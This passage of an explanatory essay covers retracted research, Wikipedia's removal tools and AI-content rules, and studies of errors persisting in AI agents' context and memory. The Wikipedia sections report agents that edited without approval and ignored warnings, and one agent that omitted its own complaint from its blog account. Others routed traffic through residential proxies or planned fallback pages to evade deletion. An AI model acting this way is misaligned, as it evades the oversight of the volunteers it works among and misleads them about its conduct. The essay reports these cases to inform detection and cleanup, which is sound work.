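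In *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice*, slides for a National Academies study in June 2025, Bakker (2025) still put the low general figure at about 5%. But Hsiao and Schneider searched articles from May 2019 or earlier, five years before NISO published its recommendations. Their result shows how poorly the older, patchier marking worked, and the newer practice may do better.

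Authors who cite a retracted paper without mentioning the retraction have not always relied on its bad result, since the citation may be a passing mention in an introduction. Retraction also seems to reduce citations overall. Hsiao and Schneider describe a study of 250 retracted papers, 240 of which had fewer citations after retraction than in an equal period before it. Papers often attract fewer citations as they age, though. In Hsiao and Schneider's own data, half of the retracted papers had no more than two citations after the year of retraction.

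The numbers therefore support the judges' premise that people go on using withdrawn texts, but they don't show that removal would stop this. Jodi Schneider, who coauthored the large count, suggested after a separate case study that many authors cite retracted papers without knowing they were retracted, according to the Illinois News Bureau. An author may be working from a PDF she saved years ago or from another paper's list of references. She would then miss both a new watermark on the journal's website and the paper's removal from it.

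Comparing marked papers with hidden ones would help settle the matter. Some publishers already hide the web version of a retracted paper and leave only the PDF, which might make such a comparison possible. NISO's list of subjects for future work includes the effect of this practice on how easily people find the papers.

### Whether AI systems notice

A language model may have learned a paper's findings without learning that the paper was retracted. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted papers. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models wrongly answered that the paper had not been retracted. When they identified a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason for it.

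Given the titles and abstracts of 34,070 papers in good standing, the models made only 28 false claims of retraction. They seem to treat almost any paper as valid unless they have learned otherwise. Because Thelwall chose high-profile retractions, the models may do even worse on obscure ones.

Internet access helps only if the system checks the paper's status and reports it. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted papers. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether it was retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 papers. Three tools designed for researchers did not do this for any paper, possibly because they search databases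 that their makers update too rarely.

The first two questions are closest to ordinary use, since a person exploring a topic has no reason to ask about retractions. In answering them, the tools presented between 2 and 8 of the 15 retracted papers without a warning. Newer models have replaced many of the systems in both studies and may check for retractions more reliably. But even a much better model has no information about a retraction issued after its training unless it looks it up.

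A chatbot that is better at finding papers can also be more likely to rely on retracted ones. *AI misuse of retracted literature* reports a test in which three chatbots each answered one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT was the best at identifying the paper behind the question, and it based 74 of its answers on retracted work. Grok 3 did so in 53 cases and DeepSeek in one. DeepSeek's count may be low because it failed to find the papers, rather than because it recognised that they were retracted.

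Taking a paper off a website does not remove its claims from a model that has already learned them. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example in which OLMo 3, an openly available model, confidently repeats a scientific claim without accounting for later corrections. A system that looks things up as it works can warn its user if it finds the paper labeled "RETRACTED:", but a missing paper gives no sign that the claims learned in training may be wrong. The warning works only if the label is in the text or data that the system receives, and software that extracts the words from a PDF may skip a watermark.

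### Reaching the people who already relied on it

Marking a faulty document works best for readers who open the official copy after the correction, because it warns them and lets them see what was wrong. Removal may better protect readers who would ignore the label. Self-represented litigants, whom both judges mentioned, may be more likely than lawyers to ignore it. Nobody seems to have measured how many readers ignore such labels.

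Neither method reaches people who read the document earlier or learned its contents second-hand. Hsiao and Schneider describe a case study that traced the influence of one retracted paper through 35 articles that had described its methods or results. Another 161 articles cited those, and 23 relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it directly, so checking every item in their reference lists would not have revealed the retraction.

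Someone has to trace the later works that relied on a retracted paper and tell the people responsible for them. NISO recommends that publishers do this, where feasible, for works that depend heavily on the paper, such as *meta-analyses*, which pool data from many studies. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* summarises COPE's new criteria, under which a review whose conclusions rest on retracted work may itself need retracting. The review's authors need to be able to read the retracted paper to work out which of their numbers came from it and whether their conclusions hold without those numbers.

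## How does Wikipedia remove AI-written edits, and what does it keep?

Wikipedia's readers can usually open withdrawn text and see what was wrong with it, as that review's author needs to do. Volunteers write the encyclopedia, and nearly every article has a public version history. When an editor removes a false sentence, it stays in that history unless someone uses a stronger form of removal. Since August 2025, Wikipedia's editors have adopted several rules on when to use these stronger forms against AI-written text.

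### Four levels of removal

Suppose an agent adds a sentence to an article about a bridge and cites a book that does not exist. On most pages, any reader who notices can revert the edit. This removes the sentence from the article and adds an entry to the page's history with the time, the account that reverted the edit and a short explanation called an *edit summary*. Anyone can still read the sentence in the history or put it back.

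*Page deletion* removes a page's current version and every earlier one from public view. Wikipedia's deletion policy, as it stood in 2024, reserves it for administrators, volunteers whom the community allows to use extra tools. They can still read and restore deleted pages. A public log lists deletions and restorations, but not who has looked at a deleted page.

*Revision deletion* lets an administrator hide any combination of the text, the edit summary and the account name for a single version in a page's history. The feature dates from 2009, according to Wikimedia Phabricator, the site where Wikipedia's developers track their work. A placeholder row stays in the page's history and in the public list of the account's edits, so readers can see that there was an edit and that somebody hid it. Other administrators can check the hidden content and reverse the decision. The revision deletion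 policy of Wikimedia Commons, Wikipedia's sister site for images, also allows any user to ask for such a check.

*Suppression* works the same way but also shuts out ordinary administrators. According to Wikipedia, only three groups can read a suppressed edit: oversighters (a small number of editors with access to private information), stewards (who hold similar powers across all the sister sites), and certain staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the sites. Editors use suppression mainly for material such as home addresses and serious libel. The suppression log is private.

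| Removal | Who may do it | Who can still read the text | What the public can see | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revert | Anyone who can edit the page | Everyone | The mistake and the repair, in the page's history | Anyone who can edit the page |
| Page deletion | Administrators | Administrators | A log entry with the title, time, administrator and reason | Administrators |
| Revision deletion | Administrators | Administrators | A placeholder in the history, and a log entry | Administrators and oversighters |
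| Suppression | Oversighters | Oversighters, stewards and some Foundation staff | A placeholder in the history | Oversighters |

The table orders the tools from mild to severe by how many people can still read the text, but the amount of evidence left for the public doesn't follow the same order. Ordinary page deletion leaves outsiders with less evidence than suppression, the most secretive tool. If an oversighter suppresses a home address in the bridge article, every reader can still see from the history that an edit took place at a certain time. If an administrator deletes an article for being advertising, the page's history disappears from public view, including any placeholders.

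All four leave the hidden text on the servers, so none is a purge in the strict sense. They differ from the two judges' withdrawn rulings mainly in that hundreds of volunteers, rather than one clerk's office, can view the hidden material.

The grounds for revision deletion are narrow. Administrators may use it for blatant copyright violations, grossly insulting or offensive material, purely disruptive material such as malicious links, and material waiting for an oversighter. They may also use it for uncontroversial housekeeping and for anything the deletion policy already allows them to remove. A citation to an invented book in a bridge article fits none of these grounds. It is an ordinary error, so editors revert it, and the false citation stays in the public page history.

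Wikipedia's policy on revision deletion also forbids administrators from using it to protect people who have behaved badly. They may not hide ordinary rudeness or accusations of misconduct without clear agreement beforehand, since other editors may need to review the exchange later. Hiding someone's unfavourable log entries for reasons the policy doesn't list counts as abuse of the tool. An administrator who ran a faulty agent could therefore not hide its errors to spare herself embarrassment. Editors wrote these limits for disputes between people, but they also address fairly well the worry that the person best placed to erase evidence of an AI agent's mistakes is often the one it would embarrass.

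### The rules for AI-written text

In February 2026 Wikipedia still had no single AI policy, according to *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*, a page kept by volunteers who find and repair AI-written text. The volunteers relied mostly on older rules about sources and copyright.

In August 2025, Wikipedia adopted its first rule to speed up the deletion of AI-written pages. Deleting an article normally takes a week of discussion. Heise's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* describes an exception for obviously machine-written pages that nobody has checked. Signs include text addressed to the chatbot's user and citations that make no sense. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* gives the examples of an article that opens with "Here is your Wikipedia article on" and a computer science article that cites research on beetles.

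These signs show that nobody read the text before posting it, so an administrator does not have to judge whether the prose sounds artificial. Wikipedia's criteria for speedy deletion also require that every version in a page's history qualify, whatever the reason for deletion. If an agent overwrote a good article with nonsense, an administrator should restore the good version rather than delete the page.

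But an agent that writes tidy prose and cites real sources would pass this test. A guideline already told editors not to generate new articles from scratch, but it did not cover AI text added to existing ones. In March 2026 editors extended the rules to cover those additions. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reported overwhelming support for the change in a discussion among more than 40 editors. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed it, singled out agents because they can work all day and cause more disruption than a person with a chatbot.

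Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using them to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, if they check the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. Translation has separate rules. The guideline also warns that some people write like a language model, so editors need evidence beyond style before they punish anyone.

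*WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* reports that heavy users of language models recognise AI-written articles correctly about 90% of the time, so an expert who tags ten pages has probably accused one person falsely. The share of false accusations also depends on how many of the articles she checks are AI-written. If half of 100 articles are AI-written and she is right 90% of the time about both kinds, she tags 45 correctly and 5 wrongly, which matches the guide's estimate. If only ten of the 100 are AI-written, the same accuracy leads her to tag nine correctly and nine wrongly, so half of her accusations are false. People who rarely use these models do little better than chance.

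### Removing text without checking it

Banning AI text left open what to do with the text already there. An account might have made 300 edits before anyone noticed it was using AI. Checking each edit means finding and reading its sources, which can take far longer than the model took to write the edit.

By June 2026 Wikipedia's editors had adopted a guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content. Once editors have established that an account has a history of AI use, they may presume that a whole series of its contributions breaks the rules and revert the series without reviewing each edit. Three requirements limit this practice.

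The account must meet one of four conditions. The first is that administrators have blocked it for AI use, even if only from some pages. The second is that it is inactive, meaning it has made no more than five edits to articles in the past 30 days. The third is that its owner has admitted using AI and agreed to the clean-up. If none of these applies, editors on a *noticeboard*, a public page for discussing problems, must have agreed that presumptive removal is appropriate.

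If the account is still blocked, its owner must have had time to appeal, usually about a week, and there must be no ongoing appeal or discussion of the block.

The edits must also match the timing and pattern of others that editors have found very likely to be AI-written. Someone therefore has to study a sample closely and work out when the account began using AI before the rest can be removed. Under the guideline, edits from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 are very unlikely to qualify.

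An editor who removes text this way should explain the removal in the edit summary, linking to the guideline and to the discussion that justifies it. The summary should also invite anyone to restore the text and take responsibility for it. A reason specific to the article is optional.

This removal notice is good because a reader who wonders why three paragraphs vanished from the bridge article can open the history, read them, and follow the link to the evidence against the account that wrote them. Git's revert and the company's customer database could both have stored such a comment, but nothing required the engineer to write one.

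Editors use a different procedure to remove whole articles. If the suspect account is the only significant contributor, an editor can put a deletion tag at the top of the page. If the tag stays for five days, an uninvolved administrator checks that the case meets the requirements and deletes the page. Anyone who objects can remove the tag, but must then check the article. Editors can propose an AI-written page for deletion repeatedly, whereas the ordinary version of this procedure allows only one proposal per page.

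Any editor may restore the text after closely checking it and its sources, rewriting what needs rewriting, and resolving any copyright problem. If others object to including the text, the editor must also reach agreement before restoring it. For a deleted article, the editor requests restoration and does the checking soon afterwards. Editors who keep restoring bad text will probably face sanctions.

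The guideline shifts the work from the person removing text to the person who wants it back. Some accurate sentences will be removed on the grounds that nobody had vouched for them. This does little harm when an edit is reverted, because any reader can still see the removed sentences and restore the good ones. But if the whole article is deleted, readers have to ask an administrator for the text before they can judge whether any of it is worth restoring.

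### TomWikiAssist, March 2026

In the first week of March, before that month's ban, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia pages about AI safety and long-term forecasting. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers who check new articles recognised the account's writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The account then disclosed that it was an agent built with Anthropic's model Claude and OpenClaw, software that lets a model act on its own. It added a statement to its user page taking responsibility for checking its sources.

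An editor posted a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude and makes it stop responding. The agent went quiet, and another editor blocked it. The agent was blocked because it lacked prior approval for automated editing, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles*. Wikipedia has long required approval for bots.

Blocked accounts can usually still edit their own *talk page*, where editors leave messages for one another. Within a week, the editor who had blocked the account asked there what the account was for. The agent replied at length and gave a name for the person who ran it. When another editor posted the special string again, the agent did not stop. It wrote a complaint about the editors' conduct and asked any uninvolved editor to file it. Administrators then took away its access to the talk page.

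In *The Interrogation* (2026), a post on its own blog, the agent named three articles it had written: "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight". It said that it had chosen them itself and that its edits cited verifiable sources.

Editors turned "Long Bets" into a redirect, which sends readers to another article. A redirect does not by itself remove earlier versions from the page's history, and The Wikipedian found the agent's article still available in archives, so anyone could judge it. The Wikipedian called it a competent summary that would pass a casual review but not an expert's, a more useful assessment than "AI slop". Only Wikipedia's administrators could have made that assessment if the text had been visible only to them. The Wikipedian does not trace what happened to the other two articles.

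The talk page corrects the agent's version of events. As The Wikipedian pointed out, the agent called the block fair in its blog post and described the editors as hostile, but left out its formal complaint against them. Someone who read only the blog post would take the agent for a puzzled newcomer facing a string of questions. The talk page shows both sides of the exchange, including where the agent cited Wikipedia's rules on civility and harassment against the people questioning it.

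The best detective work relied on records kept outside Wikipedia. The editor whom the agent had complained about wanted to know why the special string had worked once and then failed. He read through the change history of the agent's code, which was public on GitHub, and found evidence that the operator had altered the code between the two attempts. Without that evidence, editors might have concluded that the agent had learned to resist being switched off. The operator's change is the likelier explanation, and it calls for a different response.

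This discovery depended on luck. The operator had no duty to publish his code, and he could have edited its history before anyone looked, which would have hidden when he made the change.

No public history showed how much the agent had decided for itself, because an edit history records which account made a change but not who had the idea. Finding that out would require the agent's transcript, which Wikipedia has no way to demand. *The Interrogation* describes the operator as setting a direction while the agent made the specific choices. The technology site Gizmodo noted that the operator later told a reporter he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience on Wikipedia.

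The name the agent gave raises a separate problem. Wikipedia forbids revealing another editor's identity, and volunteers debated who was responsible when a program did so, possibly inaccurately. The case for suppressing a private name is much stronger than the case for suppressing a bad article. An oversighter could have hidden only the name and left the rest of the exchange readable.

### Should editors deny an agent attention?

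A well-known but non-binding essay by Wikipedia editors recommends denying recognition to vandals. It argues that some people damage pages because they enjoy the reaction, and that long discussions or lists of their exploits reward them. It advises editors to revert the damage, block the account and say as little as possible.

The TomWikiAssist case gives the advice some support. According to The Wikipedian, the account caused far more drama on its talk page than damage to the encyclopedia. The agent used the editors' questions as material for its complaint and its blog posts, and the blog posts brought press coverage. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* opens by quoting the agent's grievance at length. The coverage gave the agent's operator an audience, although nobody has shown that he wanted one.

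On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, on the Administrators' Noticeboard. Nobody was publicly promoting this agent. The Wikipedian describes it as adding AI-written text to a range of articles and ignoring warnings. It also connected through residential proxies, which disguise the source of traffic by routing it through ordinary home internet connections. When editors confronted the account, it stopped editing without arguing its case, and an administrator blocked it.

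A single edit by HermeneuticMind would have given little reason for alarm. Editors became concerned when they saw many of them together, on unrelated subjects and after several warnings. A noticeboard thread collects those edits in one place, so the next volunteer does not have to rediscover the pattern, and an editor who later meets a similar account has something to compare it with.

Presumptive removal makes the discussion thread even more important, because each edit summary should link to one. If editors deleted these threads to avoid giving an agent publicity, hundreds of reverts would link to an empty page, and someone whose good work was removed over a mistaken accusation could not find out why.

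Denying attention and keeping evidence for detection conflict less than they seem to. Attention comes from conversation and prominence, while detection needs an account name, some dates and links to the edits. Editors can stop arguing with an agent on its talk page and still record those details in a dry noticeboard thread, which would contain nearly everything a later investigator wants while offering little reward to an attention-seeker.

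Publicity has a more serious drawback, which the essay's argument about vanity does not address. A thread that explains how editors caught an agent also helps its operator avoid being caught again. The operator of TomWikiAssist apparently changed the agent's code after the special string worked in public. Agents can also adapt without their operators. In June 2026, when the moderator of a German wiki began deleting pages that OpenAI's agents had made, one of the agents noted that the pages were being deleted in alphabetical order and named another page to try if its own disappeared. It is reasonable for editors to keep some detection methods private, but the same reasoning does not apply to the list of what the agent changed, because its operator already has that list or could easily get it.

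The Wikimedia Foundation published such a list in October 2026. It had searched its sites for agents it believed OpenAI operated, after reports of their activity elsewhere. According to the Foundation's statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the edits it found were not on pages visible to general readers, and almost all were tests. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reported that some were potentially malicious attempts to use a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. No reader of an article had been misled, so the Foundation could easily have denied recognition. Instead, it released the edits as a file, which let outsiders check its description and look for the same pattern on their own wikis.

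### What disappears with a whole page

Wikipedia comes closest to losing the public evidence of an agent's mistake when it deletes a page. Deletion removes the article's text and sources, the record of who changed what, and usually the talk page where editors discussed the problems.

Deleting a page also removes its edits from the list of an account's contributions that ordinary visitors see. Suppose an agent writes ten articles with invented sources and fixes three spelling mistakes elsewhere. After administrators delete the articles, the agent's public list shows only the three spelling fixes. An outsider can still find the ten titles in Wikipedia's separate public log of who created each page, then look up the stated reasons in the deletion log, but can't read the deleted text.

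Those reasons explain the least when removal is fastest. A full deletion discussion has its own page, which editors keep, and participants often describe or quote the faults they found. The five-day route for AI-written articles relies on a thread about the account. A speedy deletion, which an administrator can make on sight, may leave only a log entry citing the rule, since the purpose is to avoid a discussion.

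Deleting an article full of beetle citations may not matter much to Wikipedia's readers, but it matters to anyone who wants to learn how agents go wrong. An outside researcher can't tell from the log whether the sources were fictitious or merely irrelevant, how long the errors lasted, or whether other editors had repeated them in other articles. She also can't estimate how often administrators delete a human's work by mistake, which seems worth knowing given the arithmetic about false accusations.

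Copies of deleted articles sometimes survive elsewhere. Web archives may have saved the page, as with "Long Bets", and a volunteer site, now inactive, collected deleted articles along with the administrator's name and the reason for deletion. An archive is more likely to have captured an article that stayed up for a month than one deleted within the hour, so the surviving copies lean towards articles that fooled people for longest.

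A redirect would often serve ordinary readers as well as deletion does. Someone who looks up the title lands on a sound article, and the bad text stays in the history for anyone who wants it. But deletion saves a lot of work for volunteers, who have thousands of titles to watch. Anybody can undo a redirect in seconds, including the agent under a new account, while only an administrator can restore a deleted page. Deletion also means that only administrators, who already know the text is false, can read the 60 or so lines of invented history in a deleted article.

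## Do mistakes left in an agent's context and memory teach it or mislead it?

A Wikipedia administrator who opens a deleted article already knows that something was wrong with it, but a language model may get no such warning about an old mistake, whether its own or another agent's. The mistake is part of the text the model processes before its next step, and it can serve as a lesson or as an example to follow.

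An agent has two such stores. Its *context* is the text the model reads before each step, including its instructions, earlier actions and their results. Its *persistent memory* holds notes or whole past runs that outlast a task, and software copies some of them into the context when a later task looks similar. Both can be shared, since one agent may hand an unfinished job and its history to another, and a team of agents may write to a common memory. A billing agent that reads the merging agent's notes relies on them much as the salesperson relied on the customer database.

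### The case for leaving failures in view

In July 2025 the team behind Manus, a general-purpose agent, advised other developers to leave wrong turns in the context. Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, argues that keeping a failed action and its error message in the context makes the model less likely to repeat the mistake. The common impulse to clean up after a failure and try again, he says, removes that evidence. He bases these claims on experience and gives no measurements.

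Keeping the history intact is also cheaper. Providers charge less for text a model has already processed, but changing an early line makes the model process everything after it again. Ji puts the price difference at ten to one for Claude Sonnet and recommends an append-only context. This is a good reason not to edit the history, but it is irrelevant to whether the model learns from it.

Some evidence suggests that agents learn from mistakes left in their context. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined runs in which an agent recovered from one error and later made another. Agents recovered from 76.0% of the later errors when they were of the same type as the first, and from 47.5% when they were of a different type. But this difference may not be due to learning, because an agent that can fix a certain type of error once can probably fix it again anyway.

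*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which a coding agent wrote proofs for a computer to check. In some attempts, the agent was given guidance based on earlier failures. With 372 attempts in each condition, the guidance raised the share of accepted attempts from 72.6% to 83.9% and roughly halved the number of turns the agent took. But the agent was reading lessons drawn from the failures, so the result doesn't show that the failed attempts themselves need to stay visible to it.

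Ji's own post contains the main objection to his advice. He warns that language models imitate the pattern of behaviour in their context, and gives the example of an agent that reviews a batch of 20 résumés and keeps repeating similar actions because it has just taken them.

### When a model follows its own bad example

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with a task that needed almost no planning or knowledge. The researchers gave a model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share of the totals were wrong, and measured its accuracy on turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model had added the right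 number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier errors did not automatically lower the score.

With a fully correct history, the largest models in this test, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect on turn 100. Their accuracy fell steadily as the share of planted errors grew. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest that models do this because they are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which after a run of wrong totals is another wrong total.

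Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering stayed just as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong. Dropping older turns from the context also helped, although this suits a task in which only the latest total matters. The researchers also read failed runs from three agent tests with more realistic tasks, and judged that roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are loose because which step in a run was wrong is often debatable.

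Newer models have the same weakness. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, planted wrong answers in the earlier turns of conversations with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without telling the models they were wrong. Accuracy fell by an average of 36% on coding problems and 37% on problems about shapes. Gemini's accuracy fell even though it could do a limited amount of reasoning before answering, so reasoning doesn't always protect a model. In seven smaller models given ten planted errors, at least three-quarters of the wrong answers to a set of science questions repeated the planted answer. Training small models on conversations with planted errors made them much more resistant to such errors, but did not reliably make them better at correcting their own mistakes.

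Neither of these experiments involved an agent using tools. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B doing chores in ALFWorld, a simulated household that the model explores through text. It completed 40.1% of tasks when it made no invalid moves, but 6.7% when failed moves and their error messages filled at least 40% of its history. Task difficulty could explain much of that gap, because harder tasks cause more errors and are also less likely to be completed.

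To separate the two causes, Wang and colleagues paused runs midway and added failed moves to the history without changing anything in the house. Adding one to three failed moves lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 8.8 percentage points, which was 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text of the same length did. Deleting one real failure from a history raised the success rate by 2.0 to 2.5 points, partly because it also shortened the history. The errors themselves therefore do harm, but much less than the raw comparison suggests.

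Deleting a failure can also backfire. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six very small models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters. When the models were asked to choose among four actions, the probability that they would choose one that had just failed rose from 0.06 to 0.54 once the failure was in the context. Most of the effect came from the exact text of the failed action, and telling the models not to repeat it did not help. But deleting the attempt and starting again produced more repetition than any other method tested, because it returned the model to the same text that had led to the mistake. Replacing the exact action with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

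### A clean history with the error still in place

The failed moves that Wang and colleagues added or deleted had changed nothing in the simulated house, so an agent lost little by not knowing about them. But if an agent mistakenly merges two customers' records, deleting the merge from the agent's history leaves them merged in the database.

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) took 319 unfinished runs in which an agent filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan, had entered a wrong value. They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 different versions of the history and let each model carry on, always with the wrong value still in the grid. They then checked the next two or three entries that needed attention, usually including the wrong one, and scored the share that were correct at the end.

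| History the model received | Entries correct at the end |
|---|---|
| The original, with the mistake | 50.1% |
| The original plus a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| The original plus a note identifying the mistake and giving the right value | 65.8% |
| A rewritten history in which the agent had entered the right value | 43.7% |

The models did worse when their history was rewritten to show the right value than when it kept the original mistake. A likely reason is that a model doesn't go back to an entry that its history shows as done. That can't be the whole explanation, because more of the loss came from other entries.

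The truthful note worked mainly because it supplied the answer. In a follow-up experiment, the correct value alone produced most of the full note's benefit, while a warning that identified the wrong entry without correcting it had no clear effect. Marking an entry as wrong may therefore do little for an agent unless the label includes the correction, which the person who finds the error may not know.

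Pakhomov and colleagues ran a second experiment in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. After an agent had changed an app's database, they either kept or reversed the change. Independently of that, they showed the next model a message saying the change had succeeded or failed. When the change had been reversed, models completed 28% of tasks after a false report of success and 45% after a true report of failure. When it had been kept, they completed 49% after a true report of success and 38% after a false report of failure. The messages differed in detail as well as truth, which may explain part of the gap.

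False reports of failure also caused new errors. In tasks where the original change had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs after being told the change had failed, compared with 4% after a true report of success. An engineer who corrects either the database or the agent's history therefore needs to check that the other still matches.

A mistake can stay in the context without doing much harm if it is accompanied by a correction. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B keep a count of the records it processed, then changed one of its past answers to make the count 10 too high. The model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the correct count came before every later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs, even though the wrong number was still in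 its history. Serval did not establish whether a single reminder would be enough.

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) compared keeping a failed action in an agent's history with removing it, adding the same explanatory note in both cases. Across 13 openly available models, the choice made little difference on average, except for two Llama models. When Llama-3.3-70B met an error it could not fix, such as denied access, it correctly stopped 95% of the time with its ordinary history, 2% of the time when the note replaced the failed action, and 100% of the time when the note followed the failed action.

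On histories from real coding sessions, one of the two models tested chose a correct next step more often when the failed action was kept (57.8%) than when it was removed (45.6%). The other model showed no clear difference. Adding the note to histories that kept the failed action had a larger effect, raising the share of correct next steps by 34 percentage points for both models. The note told the model what kind of action to take next, so this tested whether the models could follow good advice more than whether they could work out what had gone wrong.

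### Bad examples in long-term memory

A mistake in an agent's context usually lasts only as long as the task, but one in persistent memory can be retrieved months later as an example of how to do the work. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that retrieved similar past runs and used them as worked examples. One answered questions about health records, another planned a car's path, and the third identified attacks on a network. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini.

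The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, including its errors. If the agent then saved its new run, the memory held two flawed examples.

Xiong and colleagues compared several rules for which runs to store. Under one rule, another language model judged each run. Under a stricter rule, meant to simulate careful human checking, the researchers stored a run only if it matched the known answer closely enough. They also tried deleting examples that had repeatedly led to poor results, using the same judge to rate those results.

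| Rule for the memory | Health records, % correct | Driving, % successful | Network attacks, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the starting examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Store every run | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Store what a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| The same, and delete poor examples | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| Store what matches the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
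| The same, and delete poor examples | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

All three agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, though the difference was tiny for the network agent. Selective deletion helped every agent when the judge had the right answers. With the weaker judge, it helped the health agent slightly and harmed the other two, and the network agent did much worse than if it had stored nothing new.

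Companies mostly have to use the weaker kind of judge, because an agent that had the right answers would have little need for a memory. A judge that deletes good examples by mistake does less damage if someone can restore them.

### Out of the agent's sight, but not destroyed

Text can be removed from what an agent reads and still be stored elsewhere. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) tested three ways of managing the history of agents that make many attempts to improve a solution. The first kept about six recent attempts in full and discarded the rest. The second reduced each attempt to a short digest of its strategy and outcome, which made room for 42 attempts on average. The agent could still retrieve the full records. The third merged all the older attempts into one summary.

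After the first tenth of the agents' attempts, 12.0% of later attempts made with digests beat every earlier result, compared with 10.2% with recent attempts in full and 9.7% with the single summary. The digests took up about a third less context than the full attempts. The digests covered both successes and failures, so the experiment can't show how much the failures contributed.

The digests may have helped more than the ability to retrieve the originals. *When the harness decides success* (2026) describes a study of coding agents in which making removed text recoverable did not improve accuracy, but notes that the study did not separate facts an agent could look up again from facts it could not. A coding agent can reopen a file, but no agent can go back to see what the live customer database contained at 10:20.

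People investigating a failure need the original record, including the exact failed action that Gumaan's models did better without. Developers can serve both investigators and agents by giving the agent a description of the failure and the correct value, and storing the full transcript somewhere the agent doesn't routinely read.

### One false note and its copies

Separating what agents read from what people keep is harder once the mistake has spread to other records. Suppose that after the bad merge in the earlier example, the agent saves the note "Joan Meyer has moved from Leeds to Hull" in a memory it shares with the company's other agents. A month later an engineer finds the note and deletes it. By then it may have left traces in several places.

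| Where | What is there | What the repair involves |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | A copy of the note in a form that software can match to questions | Removing the entry |
| Monthly summary | "Four customers moved to Hull" | Writing it again from the remaining notes |
| Learned skill | "If two customers share a name, keep the newer address" | Withdrawing it and checking where agents have used it |
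| Billing agent's notes | "Send Meyer's invoices to Hull" | Correcting the address |
| The Hull customer's post | An invoice for the Leeds customer's orders | An apology and a new invoice |

A search for "Meyer" would find the billing agent's note but miss the summary and the skill, which don't contain her name. The skill is the most dangerous copy because it can cause the same error with customers who weren't involved in the original merge. Deleting the summary would also be a poor fix, because the other three customers may really have moved.

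An error corrected in one copy can also return from another. If the engineer corrects the summary but overlooks the billing agent's note, next month's summary may report the move again. An example-based memory like those in Xiong and colleagues' study is even harder to correct, because later runs that imitated a bad example are stored as separate entries.

To find all the copies, the engineer needs a record of what each one came from. *Always-On Agents* recommends tracking every stored item's source, creation time and processing history. The survey also lists five properties that an agent's memory should have, one of which is that deletions spread to derived copies. It observes that nothing in today's language-model agents prevents a deleted record from surviving in such a copy. It proposes a test that scores how well a system changes and repairs its stored information, as well as whether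 it answers questions correctly.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, reviewed 683 papers and found that researchers had concentrated on what enters an agent's memory, when the agent retrieves it and how to block immediate harm. Evidence on repairing copies of a false note "remains sparse", partly because success is hard to prove. Researchers have to check every place from which the note could influence the agent again, whereas a single harmful result is enough to show that a false note can spread. Chen and colleagues argue that this checking should continue after the agent resumes work and starts learning again. A test run only on the day of the repair would miss errors in summaries the agent writes later.

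Deleting the original note first makes all of this harder, because the engineer would use its wording, date and identifier to look for the copies. Chen and colleagues distinguish permission to store something from permission to let it influence a decision, and she can withdraw only the second. She could move the false note to an archive that the agents can't search, and keep it there at least until she has traced the copies. In the shared memory, she could replace it with a correction: "Joan Meyer of Leeds and Joan Meyer of Hull are different people."

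## Can a blameless postmortem work when an AI agent made the error?

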